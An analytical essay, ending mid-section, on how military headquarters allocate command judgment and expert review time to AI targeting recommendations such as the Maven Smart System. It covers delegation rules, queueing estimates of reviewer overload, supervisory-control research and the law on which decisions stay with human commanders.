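# Allocating Command Judgment and Expert Attention in AI-Assisted Military Decisions

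## Command, delegation and AI decision support

Military commanders set objectives and limits, delegate most decisions to subordinates and keep a few for themselves. Staffs of analysts, weapons specialists and lawyers prepare those decisions, and since the late 2010s software has done a growing share of the preparation. Decision-support systems gather data and recommend or rank options but do not themselves release weapons. They now produce recommendations faster than the people around a commander can examine them, so a headquarters has to decide whose attention each recommendation gets. This problem also exists in logistics and campaign planning, but it is most serious in targeting, the work of choosing what to strike and with what, because the decisions there are lethal and often hurried.

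### One target, from detection to assessment

Armed forces call targeting deliberate when there is time to put the target into a plan, and dynamic when the target turns up too late for that. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides dynamic targeting into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and treats the two types as essentially the same work, differing only in timing. A dynamic case therefore shows the whole targeting process in a shorter period.

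Take an invented one. A drone camera picks up a truck that may carry a missile launcher, parked beside a school.

The drone was there because intelligence staff had drawn up a collection plan from the commander's priorities, which is the find step. To fix the target, analysts turn more sensors on the truck to identify it and pinpoint its location. For positive identification, NATO's joint targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, requires "reasonable certainty" that the target is a valid military objective. If the extra sensors have to come off another task, the air component commander, who runs air operations for the joint force, may have to approve the switch, though staff in the operations center can often do it themselves. Sensor crews then track the truck continuously and watch how civilians come and go around the school. If the crews lose the truck, the analysts return to the fix step.

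The target step is often the longest. Operations staff check the truck against the no-strike list, the restricted target list, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that limit when and how a force may fight. Specialists the U.S. Air Force calls targeteers match a weapon to the truck and estimate the collateral damage. Someone must also validate the target by confirming that a strike would be lawful and would still serve the commander's objectives. Judge advocates, the military's lawyers, review all this and advise, but the Air Force leaves the ultimate decision to commanders and operators. The file then goes to whoever has the authority to approve the strike.

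Once that person approves, the operations center confirms that the target is hostile and sends the order to the aircrew, who must receive and understand it before they release the weapon. Afterwards sensors collect images of the result, and analysts judge whether the strike had the desired effect and whether to recommend another.

In deliberate targeting, committees make the same checks. In NATO's process, the joint force commander or a delegate chairs a board that validates targets and includes operations, intelligence and legal staff. The commander later approves a prioritized target list, which is a formal order to engage.

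Most of these steps settle questions of fact, such as whether the object is a launcher, where it is, and how far fragments will carry. The law of war also requires a judgment about whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A collateral-damage estimate covers the expected harm, but no formula gives the military advantage or determines how much a destroyed launcher counts against an injured child. Command judgment is this kind of weighing, in which a commander balances military gain, risk, law and consequences where no rule settles the answer. Commanders also need it when time is short. The Air Force expects them to weigh the danger of a rushed strike against the danger of letting the target escape, and to tell their staffs beforehand how much risk they will accept.

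### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Three words for a commander's position run together in ordinary speech. Authority is the right to take a decision, and a commander can pass it to a subordinate. Responsibility is the duty to do a particular task properly. Accountability is the duty to answer for a decision and its results, and it stays with the commander after the authority has gone down the chain. (Military documents often write "responsibility" for both duties, which does not help.)

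Suppose the general in the invented case lets the colonel who runs current operations approve strikes on launchers. A major estimates the collateral damage for one strike but forgets to check when the school day ends. The colonel approves the strike, and children die. The major was responsible for the estimate. The colonel had the authority to approve the strike and was responsible for reading the estimate critically. The general never reviewed the strike but is still accountable for choosing that colonel, for the instructions and for what followed.

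Armed forces delegate authority because the people nearest the evidence can act sooner and often know more. NATO calls the right to approve a strike "target engagement authority" and wants it held at the lowest practical level. A holder may delegate it further only where the rules permit and after considering the kind of target, the weapons, the risk and the likely collateral damage. The U.S. Air Force would place it with whichever command post has the best information and direct communications with the weapon's operators, so the air component commander may delegate it to the director of the operations center or the chief of combat operations.

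NATO requires a component command to ensure that any target it passes down has already been validated and approved, but that approval does not relieve lower commanders of their own duties under international law and the rules of engagement. The delegating commander also still answers for the result, so delegation adds people who must answer for a strike without removing any.

The phrase "cannot be delegated" causes more trouble than any of these terms, because people use it for three separate rules.

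A requirement for command judgment sometimes means that a human, not a machine, must make the decision. Under this rule the human can be of any rank, a captain as well as a general. Most debate about autonomous weapons concerns this kind of rule, and Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is the U.S. policy on the subject.

Some military decisions are reserved for people at or above a certain rank, which excludes lower-ranking officers, such as lieutenant colonels, as well as computers. NATO calls a target sensitive when a strike on it needs review and approval at the alliance's strategic level or in national capitals. The Air Force warns that striking a power grid that serves both an air base and a city may need approval from a higher authority, and that for some sensitive targets the authority sits above the joint force commander.

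Sometimes it means only that the general may delegate the decision entirely but remains accountable for it.

Of the three rules, only the one about rank requires cases to go to a senior commander. A ban on machine decisions requires a qualified human, and a headquarters has many. Retained accountability requires clear instructions and some way to find out what subordinates did with them. A staff that thinks all three rules require the general's review will overload the general, while one that applies only the accountability rule could let a major approve a strike that the alliance meant to reserve for member governments. It helps to distinguish reserved decisions, which law, policy or a commander's order keeps with a human at a named level of command, from delegable decisions, which a subordinate, or a machine within set limits, may take under a commander's instructions.

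### Humans in the loop, humans on the loop, and Maven

A system with a "human in the loop" waits for a person's approval before each action. A system with a "human on the loop" acts by itself while a person watches and can halt it. If the person does nothing, the first system holds fire and the second fires. People use both terms loosely, and neither term indicates how much the person understood, so an officer who approves strike after strike without reading the files is still in the loop.

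The Maven Smart System, the best-known American decision-support system for targeting, keeps a human in the loop in that sense. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published a detailed description of it, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The description draws partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, which integrates the software, so some of it is a vendor's account of its own product.

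Maven grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. By one journalist's count, it combined 179 data sources on one map at U.S. Central Command in 2024, and it has added more since. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone imagery with a yellow box, and human analysts review and validate the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user then selects a detected target and compares the available strike aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, while the software ranks the candidates. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the effect. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, recalled that staffs had once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Maven now also uses language models, which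 a former technology chief of the program described as helping analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action.

Maven helps to find the truck by the school, fix its location, track it, pair it with a weapon and assess the damage to it after a strike. It does not hold engagement authority. Palantir's own list of Maven's capabilities, which is incomplete, includes nothing that amounts to deciding whether harm to the school would be excessive.

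Still, the distinction between supporting a decision and making one is less clear in practice than in definition. A ranked list determines which options an officer looks at first, and a label in a yellow box already marks an object as worth striking. People also tend to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should have led them to reject it, which psychologists call automation bias. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigor or quality of judgment. Its evidence is about output, chiefly more than 1,000 targets struck in the first day of the war in Iran and a very small targeting cell in an exercise. The figures and the claim about judgment may both be right, but assessing the claim would require different evidence, namely how many of the approvals were sound.

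### Why cheap prediction makes judgment dearer

The standard theoretical account of how such software affects a headquarters comes from economics. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2020) divides any decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, which includes recognizing a launcher in a blurred image as well as forecasting where it will go next. Judgment means specifying payoffs, that is, what is worth having and what is worth risking to get it. When the price of a good falls, demand rises for the goods people use with it, as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. Machine learning has made prediction easier and so raises demand for judgment in the same way, because somebody has to decide what follows from each new prediction.

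The argument has an exception that may matter as much to a headquarters as the rule. If a commander can state in advance exactly which action should follow which prediction, one judgment covers any number of cases and a machine can apply it. With a no-strike list, for example, someone decides once that hospitals are off limits, and a clerk or a program can then check a thousand targets against the list. Senior people tend to make judgments of this kind. When cases vary too much for advance instructions, junior people tend to make the judgments, deciding each case as it arises. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect most cases in war to be too varied for advance instructions, and they classify military tasks by two conditions.

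| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-defined judgment** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

A single strike can involve decisions from several of these cells. For example, if a truck is beside a school, identifying the truck is a matter of data, but deciding whether to hit it is a difficult judgment however good the imagery is.

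The hopeful part of the argument, that machine prediction and human judgment will strengthen each other, assumes that the data are good and that the people in charge know what they value. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, the later journal version, warn that both conditions may be missing or weaker in war. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, is just as doubtful about the data, citing corruption, classification barriers and spoofing by adversaries. He concludes that AI will improve short-term political forecasting but that nobody can rely on it for judgment.

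An enemy can attack either premise. It can poison the data a model learns from, or adopt tactics that the training data never contained. It can also make the judgments harder without interfering with the predictions. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect adversaries of an AI-equipped force to present it with more morally fraught targets, and a launcher beside a school is one such target. The values may already be unsettled, since allies in one coalition can fight under different rules of engagement. Goldfarb and Lindsay also write that "everyone is responsible, and no one is" as judgment spreads through an organization.

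The argument itself also has weaknesses. It concludes that humans will matter more whether the data are good, because judgment complements prediction, or bad, because the predictions fail. Only tasks in the top left cell of the table could count against this conclusion. How many wartime tasks belong there is an empirical question, but the essay's answer rests on history and general reasoning, with no measurements. Targeting staffs have in fact turned a good deal of judgment into advance rules, such as no-strike lists and collateral-damage limits.

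The distinction between prediction and judgment has also become less clear since 2020. A language model that drafts a course of action is still predicting text, but the draft has priorities built into it, and a tired staff officer may not notice that nobody chose them. The case for human judgment now has to rest on who is entitled to set those priorities and who will answer for them, rather than on what the software can produce.

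For a commander, the most important gap in the economic argument is that higher demand for judgment does not create more of it. A headquarters that receives many more predictions but has the same commander and, say, the same three lawyers can give each case less thought, and nothing in the economics prevents that.

### The willingness to say no

Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, claims that the scarcest resource in a headquarters is no longer time but "the willingness to say no." Denzel, a Marine Corps officer, worked on a campaign plan at U.S. Forces Japan, where planners used language models every day, mostly Anthropic's Claude through Maven. When they asked the models to define the command's roles and missions, each answer was orderly and defensible, but each failed at a different point, usually by promoting one role at the expense of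 another.

The planners found the machine's framings most useful where they broke down. New framings took little effort to produce, so the planners could generate several, find where each one failed and take the failures to the commander. They eventually recommended that the commander stop looking for a single framing and accept three roles with separate missions. Denzel worried that a staff would stop earlier, because a balanced, complete-looking plan is now so easy to produce that it can be mistaken for a decision before anyone has chosen which objective should give way to another. He recommends that staffs show commanders the machine's framings together with the places where they fail.

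This is one officer's testimony about one headquarters, and it concerns campaign plans. Strike approvals differ in what the officer refuses and how much time is available. Denzel uses "say no" to mean denying an objective its share of resources, whereas an officer reviewing a strike rejects a recommendation about a particular truck. The psychology is probably similar, since a plausible recommendation is easy to accept and a refusal needs a reason. Denzel wants commanders and staffs to slow down, and a campaign plan allows it. But the U.S. Air Force notes that staffs may have to complete dynamic targeting in minutes, and even an officer willing to refuse a bad strike needs enough time to find out that it is bad.

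## Counting the decisions and the time available to judge them

A headquarters can work out beforehand whether its people will have enough time to catch a bad strike. For each kind of decision they face daily, the staff record the number of cases, the minutes a proper review takes, the deadline and who decides. They multiply the cases by the minutes to get the review time needed each day, then use the deadlines and the list of deciders to check whether anyone will have that time when the cases arrive.

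### The list

Take a fictional headquarters, with invented numbers throughout. Its software makes 600 recommendations a day.

| Recommendation (all figures invented) | Number per day | Minutes of review | Deadline | Decider | Hours of review per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a label on an object in an image | 320 | 2.5 | 1 hour | Analyst | 13.3 |
| Move a sensor to another task | 140 | 4 | 10 minutes | Operations duty officer | 9.3 |
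| Add a target to the planned list | 90 | 6 | End of day | Chair of the targeting board | 9.0 |
| Strike a target that has just appeared | 50 | 10 | 30 minutes | Commander | 8.3 |
| All recommendations | 600 | 4 on average | | | 40 |

The commander has six hours a day to review cases, after sleep, meetings and other duties. Reviewing all 600 cases would take 40 hours. The staff thought only the strikes warranted the commander's time, but reviewing those alone would take 8.3 hours, which is still more than the commander has.

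Decision counts and deadlines are fairly easy to collect, because the software logs when each recommendation appeared and a planner can estimate when it would have become useless. The time needed to review a recommendation properly is harder to measure, because timing reviewers on a busy day only measures how fast they work under pressure. A staff would get a better estimate by giving qualified reviewers complete files and no queue, planting known errors in some files, and timing how long the reviewers take to find them.

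The count also has to cover the worst days, because a staff sized for an average day would fail on them. Brigadier General Steven Carpenter, who heads the U.S. Army's multidomain command in Europe, wants his forces ready to process more than 1,500 potential targets a day while they fend off up to 1,200 incoming missiles and drones. He takes Ukraine's worst day as his model, according to Fakti.bg's *САЩ ще използват AI за насочване при атаки с дронове и ракети*, a Bulgarian summary of a Business Insider article.

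The count needs a separate line for each person who has to judge something. In a scenario on The Cove, an Australian Army site, an officer has ninety seconds to authorise a strike and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. A partner nation's intelligence cell has spent sixteen hours studying the target's routine. If the staff recorded only the ninety seconds, they would miss the legal officer's shorter limit and most of the work that went into the case.

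### What the public figures measure

Published figures about the Maven Smart System look like ready-made entries for such a list, but most of them measure something other than review.

The best-known staffing figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), which reports on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and its development of Maven through an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. With roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, the corps had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members." Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The interviewees are anonymous, and the comparison includes no target count or error rate. It may also count only the people inside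 the corps's cell but everyone who supported the 2003 cell.

Later versions dropped these qualifications. CSET, the Georgetown research center that published Probasco's study, wrote in 2026 that a 20-person team had done what "had required a team of 2,000." Pakistan Observer's *AI-enabled war on Iran* then placed the 20-person cell in the Iran war instead of the exercise. Probasco's evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the software saves a great deal of labor in finding, collecting and passing on data. Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, gave an example of that saving in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. In the first exercise, in 2020, passing a target digitally to a Marine missile system took 743 minutes, and a few years later it took less than one. The target was an inflatable tank in the open, and the 743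 minutes measure how long the handover took, not how long anyone spent thinking about the target.

The figure of 80 targets an hour comes from Katrina Manson's 2024 reporting for Bloomberg, in which one targeting officer estimated that he could sign off on that many with Maven, compared with 30 without it. If he handles cases one at a time, he would spend 45 seconds on each with the software and two minutes without it. Pakistan Observer also calculates 45 seconds but treats it as a commander's whole assessment of proportionality and law. The officer was describing a sign-off, and other people had presumably worked on each file before it reached him. Still, 45 seconds is very little time to notice their mistakes.

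The figure of a thousand decisions an hour is a goal that Probasco attributed to Army leaders, who hoped that firing units would make "one thousand high-quality decisions" in that time. She counted both choosing and dismissing a target as decisions. Army Times instead describes a single commander processing 1,000 tactical decisions with help from soldiers and software. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* describes the task as sorting 1,000 objects into friend or foe, which is closer to the labels in the top row of the table than to the strikes in the bottom row. Vision of Humanity converts the goal to one decision every 3.6 seconds and suggests that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, has confirmed that his forces reached it. Cooper had claimed only that AI tools shorten processes from hours or days to seconds.

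Burak Oktenli's *The Hour That Worked* (RUSI) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, beginning on February 28, 2026. By March 5 the total had passed 2,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites an April 8 White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That fits the CSIS estimate, reported in Al-Monitor (2026), that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

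Sources report these totals in different units. *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) describes the 13,000 targets as 13,000 airstrikes, although one target may need several strikes and one strike may use several bombs. NDTV counts about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours and elsewhere calls them missiles. The totals also depend on which countries' targets are included. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, far above the American figure for the same days. The 5,000 probably includes Israel's targets, since Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, also finds a much higher total when it combines the two countries.

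AI's contribution to the tempo is uncertain. CSIS calls the first-day total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Cooper more modestly puts it at nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Airwars reports that Israel claimed 1,600 targets in the first 24 hours of its September 2024 campaign against Hezbollah. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* credits software in general for the pace and precision, and AI only "to a limited extent thus far."

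None of these totals includes the recommendations that people rejected, which also took time to read. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check them was eroding. If each of the 5,000 took four minutes to judge, as in the fictional headquarters, a day's output would occupy 42 people for eight hours without a break.

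### Eighty-six seconds

Dividing the 86,400 seconds in a day by 1,000 targets gives one target every 86 seconds. Critics of the war have turned this into the claim that a human being had 86 seconds to decide on each strike. The Times calculated the hourly rate instead, about 42 targets. Avaz's *SAD vjerovatno koristio umjetnu inteligenciju u napadu na školu u Iranu* reports these as 42 "proposed" targets, although the 1,000 were targets that American forces had hit.

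The average interval between strikes is 86 seconds. That would be the time available per decision only if one person approved every strike, one after another, for 24 hours without a break, and no public account describes anyone doing that. The worry behind the claim is still reasonable. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that targeting may move faster than humans can check it. Former officials suggested much the same in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

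People work in parallel. If 30 reviewers (an invented number) each handle separate cases around the clock, together they can finish one every 86 seconds while spending 43 minutes on each. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian site summarizing The Economist, Central Command divides the work among several groups. The intelligence directorate maintains a database of thousands of potential targets and lists of protected sites, and specialists match weapons to targets. A strategy directorate assembles a war plan, which an operations team breaks into air tasking orders that typically look two days ahead.

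Much of the work also happens before the strikes begin. CSET puts the standard planning cycle for a day's air sorties at 72 hours. The commentator msukhareva writes that the United States built its target list for Iran months in advance. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht, allows that planners may have identified the targets long before but does not rule out that AI systems generated them quickly, according to Mail.ru's *FT*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times report. The strike rates give some support to the idea of a stored list. Israel's total in Lebanon fell from 1,600 on the first day to 280, and the American pace in Iran fell by more than half, as would be expected if forces started with a backlog of prepared targets and then had to find new ones. Shortages of munitions or tired crews could produce the same drop.

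The interval between strikes does not measure how long each decision took. In an earlier operation, in June 2025, American B-2 bombers dropped 14 very large bombs on Iranian nuclear sites in roughly 25 minutes, or one every 107 seconds. Oktenli points out that planners and engineers had spent years deciding which weapon to use and how many each site needed.

Correcting the arithmetic does not show that the reviews in Iran were adequate. Global Security Review rejects the idea that strikes go through in seconds without meaningful review, because analysts and legal teams each do their part, but their involvement does not show how long the reviews took. Evidence about review times has to come from people who did the reviewing or watched it. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) cites one such report from Gaza that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list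 of 37,000. If that is accurate, it is much stronger evidence of hurried approval than any average time per strike calculated from a day's total.

Earlier vetting can also be poor or out of date. On the first day of the Iran war, an American Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to Oktenli, the military's preliminary findings trace the strike to data about nine years old, from when the building belonged to a military compound. He blames the compressed targeting cycle for removing the time in which somebody would have checked. But Woodcock and Dorsey report that a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said in a documentary that facility records had gone years without review, although the rules required developed targets to be revalidated every three to five years. He also said that analysts had fully developed only a small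 fraction of the potential targets in Iran. If he is right, the records went out of date when nobody was under time pressure. A headquarters that relies on earlier work should therefore add to its list the date on which someone last checked the evidence.

### The commander's queue

In the fictional headquarters, suppose the staff cut the commander's share to 24 decisions a day, averaging ten minutes each, leaving aside how they choose which 24. These decisions take up four of the commander's six hours, so utilisation, the share of a reviewer's available time that cases take up, is 67 percent. Even with two hours to spare, the average case waits 20 minutes before the commander opens it, because cases arrive in clumps and some take far longer than ten minutes.

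The simplest formula for this comes from queueing theory:

mean wait = average review time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

With 24 decisions, the wait is 10 × 0.667 ÷ 0.333, or 20 minutes. Eight more decisions raise utilisation to 89 percent and the wait to 10 × 0.889 ÷ 0.111, or 80 minutes, so increasing the commander's workload by a third quadruples the wait. At 36 decisions, the work takes up all six hours, the divisor is zero, and the queue grows without limit.

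The deadlines make matters worse. A new target in this headquarters has a 30-minute deadline and the review takes ten minutes, so the commander has to open the file within 20. The same model also gives the share of files the commander would open too late.

| Decisions per day (invented) | Utilisation | Mean wait | Cases that wait more than 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 33% | 5 minutes | 9% |
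| 24 | 67% | 20 minutes | 34% |
| 28 | 78% | 35 minutes | 50% |
| 32 | 89% | 80 minutes | 71% |

So a commander with two free hours a day would still open about a third of urgent cases too late. If most of the 24 decisions are urgent, the staff must either send the commander fewer or let someone else decide them when the commander is busy.

The formula applies when a single reviewer takes cases in order of arrival. Cases must arrive independently of one another, at a steady average rate, while the reviewer is on duty. Review times must follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. No case can leave the queue before its turn, and the queue must have run long enough to settle into its average behavior.

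A real headquarters will violate most of these assumptions. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the mean waits would halve, to 10 and 40 minutes. If the commander began each day with an empty queue, the busiest rows of the table would overstate the wait, because a backlog of that size takes more than six hours to build up. But one satellite pass can produce a dozen cases at once, which lengthens the wait. Taking urgent cases first shortens their wait and lengthens it for the others, and if a launcher drives away, its case leaves the queue undecided. The exact minutes are therefore not very reliable. The steep rise in waits near full utilisation is much more dependable, because it appears under almost any pattern of irregular arrivals.

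### Why reviewers need spare time

Researchers who study unmanned vehicles have measured similar limits on people. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined fan-out as the number of robots that one person can operate at once. They estimated it from interaction time, which is how long a robot needs the operator's attention, and neglect time, which is how long it then works acceptably alone:

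fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) ÷ interaction time

A drone that needs one minute of attention and then flies usefully for nine has a fan-out of ten, meaning one operator can in theory control ten of them. This works only if the drones need attention in perfect rotation and the operator is busy every minute of the day. The headquarters makes the same unrealistic assumptions if it divides the commander's 360 minutes by ten minutes per decision and plans for 36 decisions.

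*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds the time that vehicles spend waiting for their operator. A vehicle may wait while the operator recalls what it was doing, deals with another vehicle, or fails to notice that it needs help. In simulation, including these waits cut the predicted number of vehicles per operator by up to 67 percent, and failure to notice accounted for most of the delay. A highly automated design, in which the software acted unless the operator objected, required far less of the operator's attention, but its predicted capacity was still 36 percent below the estimate without waits. A headquarters that plans to show its experts only the exceptions should expect a similar loss, because an expert who has not followed the routine cases needs time to understand the situation.

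The usual rule of thumb is to keep people busy for no more than 70 percent of their time. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 U.S. Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight toward urgent targets. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles while doing other tasks. Performance and situational awareness fell significantly with 16 missiles, and the researchers proposed that performance decays when people are busy more than 70 percent of the time. This is the closest experiment to targeting work in the supervisory control literature, but its participants were retasking missiles on a screen and didn't have to weigh harm to a school against the value of destroying a launcher. The right limit for a lawyer reading strike files could well be lower, so a headquarters should start at 70 percent and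 adjust the figure when its own reviewers begin to miss planted errors.

*Как искусственный интеллект меняет правила ведения войны*, a November 2026 article in the Russian magazine Expert, lists the same shortage of attention as one of the limits on drone swarms, along with communications and onboard computing. The more drones one operator handles, the more often that operator has to leave a decision to the onboard AI. The article offers no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible and applies equally to a staff. Overloaded reviewers end up delegating to the software whether or not their commander chose to.

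In the fictional headquarters, three expert reviewers working eight hours each have 1,440 minutes a day. At 70 percent utilisation, which leaves a 30 percent margin, they can spend 1,008 minutes on cases, enough for 168 six-minute reviews. If the headquarters planned for 100 percent utilisation, it would schedule 240 reviews, and on most days the experts would finish the last 72 late or rush them.

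The wait also depends on whether the experts can cover for one another. If any of the three can take any case, the average wait at 70 percent is a little over three minutes, on the same assumptions as before. If one is a lawyer, one an imagery analyst and one a weapons specialist, each has a separate queue, and the average wait is 14 minutes. In either case, the experts can review 168 of the day's 600 recommendations, and the other 432 will get no expert review.

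## Which decisions law and policy keep with human commanders

The fictional headquarters gets 432 recommendations a day that no expert will see, and its commander can decide perhaps two dozen cases. Before the staff pass a decision to a lower level or to software, they must know whether they are allowed to. Treaties, statutes, department directives and statements by heads of government all reserve some decisions for humans, though some are much more binding than others. Most require only that a human decide, and few specify that person's rank. The best-known American policy does not cover decision-support systems.

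### Article 57 and those who "plan or decide upon an attack"

The law of armed conflict binds every armed force. Its fullest list of precautions is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack." For the truck beside the school, those people would have to do everything feasible to verify that the truck is a military objective. They would have to choose a weapon and a method that avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians. The proportionality test would bar the strike if they expected civilian harm that was excessive for the military advantage. If a different target offered a similar advantage with less danger to civilians, they would have to choose that one.

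More than 170 states have joined the treaty, including Britain and Australia. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the proportionality rule and a duty to take feasible precautions as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

Article 57 does not specify a rank, so a captain who decides on an attack has the same duties as a general who does, and so do the staff officers who plan it. When Switzerland ratified the treaty in 1982, it declared that these duties would fall only on officers commanding at battalion level or above, but it withdrew the declaration in 2005. A headquarters can move the decision down several levels without breaking Article 57, provided the person who receives it can carry out the checks.

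The duties also continue after approval, because the attacker must cancel or suspend a strike once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Britain declared on ratification that this duty extends only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to stop the attack. That reading is sensible, but it means an analyst who sees children walk up to the truck may have no power to stop the strike, while the officer who has that power may be looking at another screen. A headquarters can fix this by giving whoever watches the target a way to halt the attack.

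"Feasible" generally means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. If software can compare a target file with last week's imagery in ten seconds, an officer will struggle to argue that the comparison was not feasible. It is harder to say whether a headquarters can make checks infeasible by choosing a faster tempo. A staff that skips checks because an enemy missile is about to launch can argue that it had no time. That argument looks much weaker if the staff skipped them only to strike 500 targets today instead of 300.

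### Why proportionality is thought to need a person

The duties listed in Article 57 can only fall on people, although the list does not use the word "human" and its drafters in the 1970s had little reason to add it. For autonomous weapons, the U.S. Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* states explicitly that the rules on attacks bind persons and that nobody expects the weapon itself to make legal determinations. An officer who relies on software to rank targets therefore keeps every duty the officer had before.

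Many lawyers go further and maintain that only a person can weigh military advantage against civilian harm. One argument is that the two have no common unit. In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal. The committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the same relative weight to military advantage and civilian harm, and it expected commanders with different backgrounds to disagree in close cases. It settled on the judgment of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard, which seems to presuppose that a person makes the decision.

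Advantage also depends on what the commander intends. A launcher may matter a great deal on the morning before a river crossing and very little the day after, and only a few people may know that the crossing is planned. Finally, a court can punish a person but not a program.

The argument from punishment is the strongest of these, because somebody has to adopt the program's result and answer for it, however well the program does the weighing. The other two are open to objections. The lack of a common unit is a problem for people too, as the committee admitted, and a program trained on the choices of experienced commanders might be more consistent than the commanders. A staff could also, at least in principle, enter the commander's intentions into the software.

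But that argument supports a narrower rule than some of its advocates want. It requires a person behind every weighing but doesn't settle whether that person must weigh each strike separately or may set terms in advance for many. A commander might decide once that destroying any launcher in an empty stretch of desert is worth the small risk to a passing herdsman, and let subordinates or machines apply that decision for a day. Nobody could responsibly do the same for launchers beside schools, because the relevant facts differ between schools and change between noon and three o'clock. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offense or defense, but does not specify whether a single shot, a salvo or a day's operation counts as one attack. Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about that question.

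The law sets a minimum standard. A lawful strike may still be unwise, and rules of engagement usually forbid some lawful strikes or reserve the decision for higher commanders.

### Nuclear weapons and Eisenhower's exception

Under U.S. policy, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, which excludes generals as well as machines. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 made it U.S. policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The provision carries more weight than a speech, but it is weaker than a prohibition because Congress wrote it as a statement of policy and attached no penalty.

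In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries had said so together. The statement is a political commitment with no means of verification, and either government can abandon it without breaking a treaty. It covers the decision to use the weapons but not the warning systems and analysis on which a president would base that decision.

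The American side of the commitment has probably lost one of its supporting policies. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 with a framework that barred agencies from removing the human in the loop for actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. It also barred AI estimates of collateral damage before a strike unless the system had been rigorously tested and trained personnel oversaw it. In June 2026 President Donald Trump replaced the memorandum "and associated guidance", presumably including the framework, with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, though it provides for a classified annex.

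Presidents have not always kept the decision to use nuclear weapons to themselves, either. In May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorized senior commanders to use the weapons without asking him, and by the end of 1959 the commanders had detailed instructions. The authority covered defense against an attack on the United States or its forces when there was no time to get a decision from the president. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept versions of the arrangement. The documents stayed secret until the 1990s, so for decades most Americans believed that only the president could authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

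Eisenhower feared that a surprise attack would kill him or cut his communications, leaving nobody able to respond. So he made the judgment in advance, writing down the conditions for a response and choosing who could act on them. This moved the decision to a lower rank but left it with a human. A later president could in principle relax the policy requiring a human, so some members of Congress want to replace it with a statutory ban.

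### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on weapons that select their own targets is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It is an order that binds the department's own personnel, and the department can revise it. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let the commanders and operators who use them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment."

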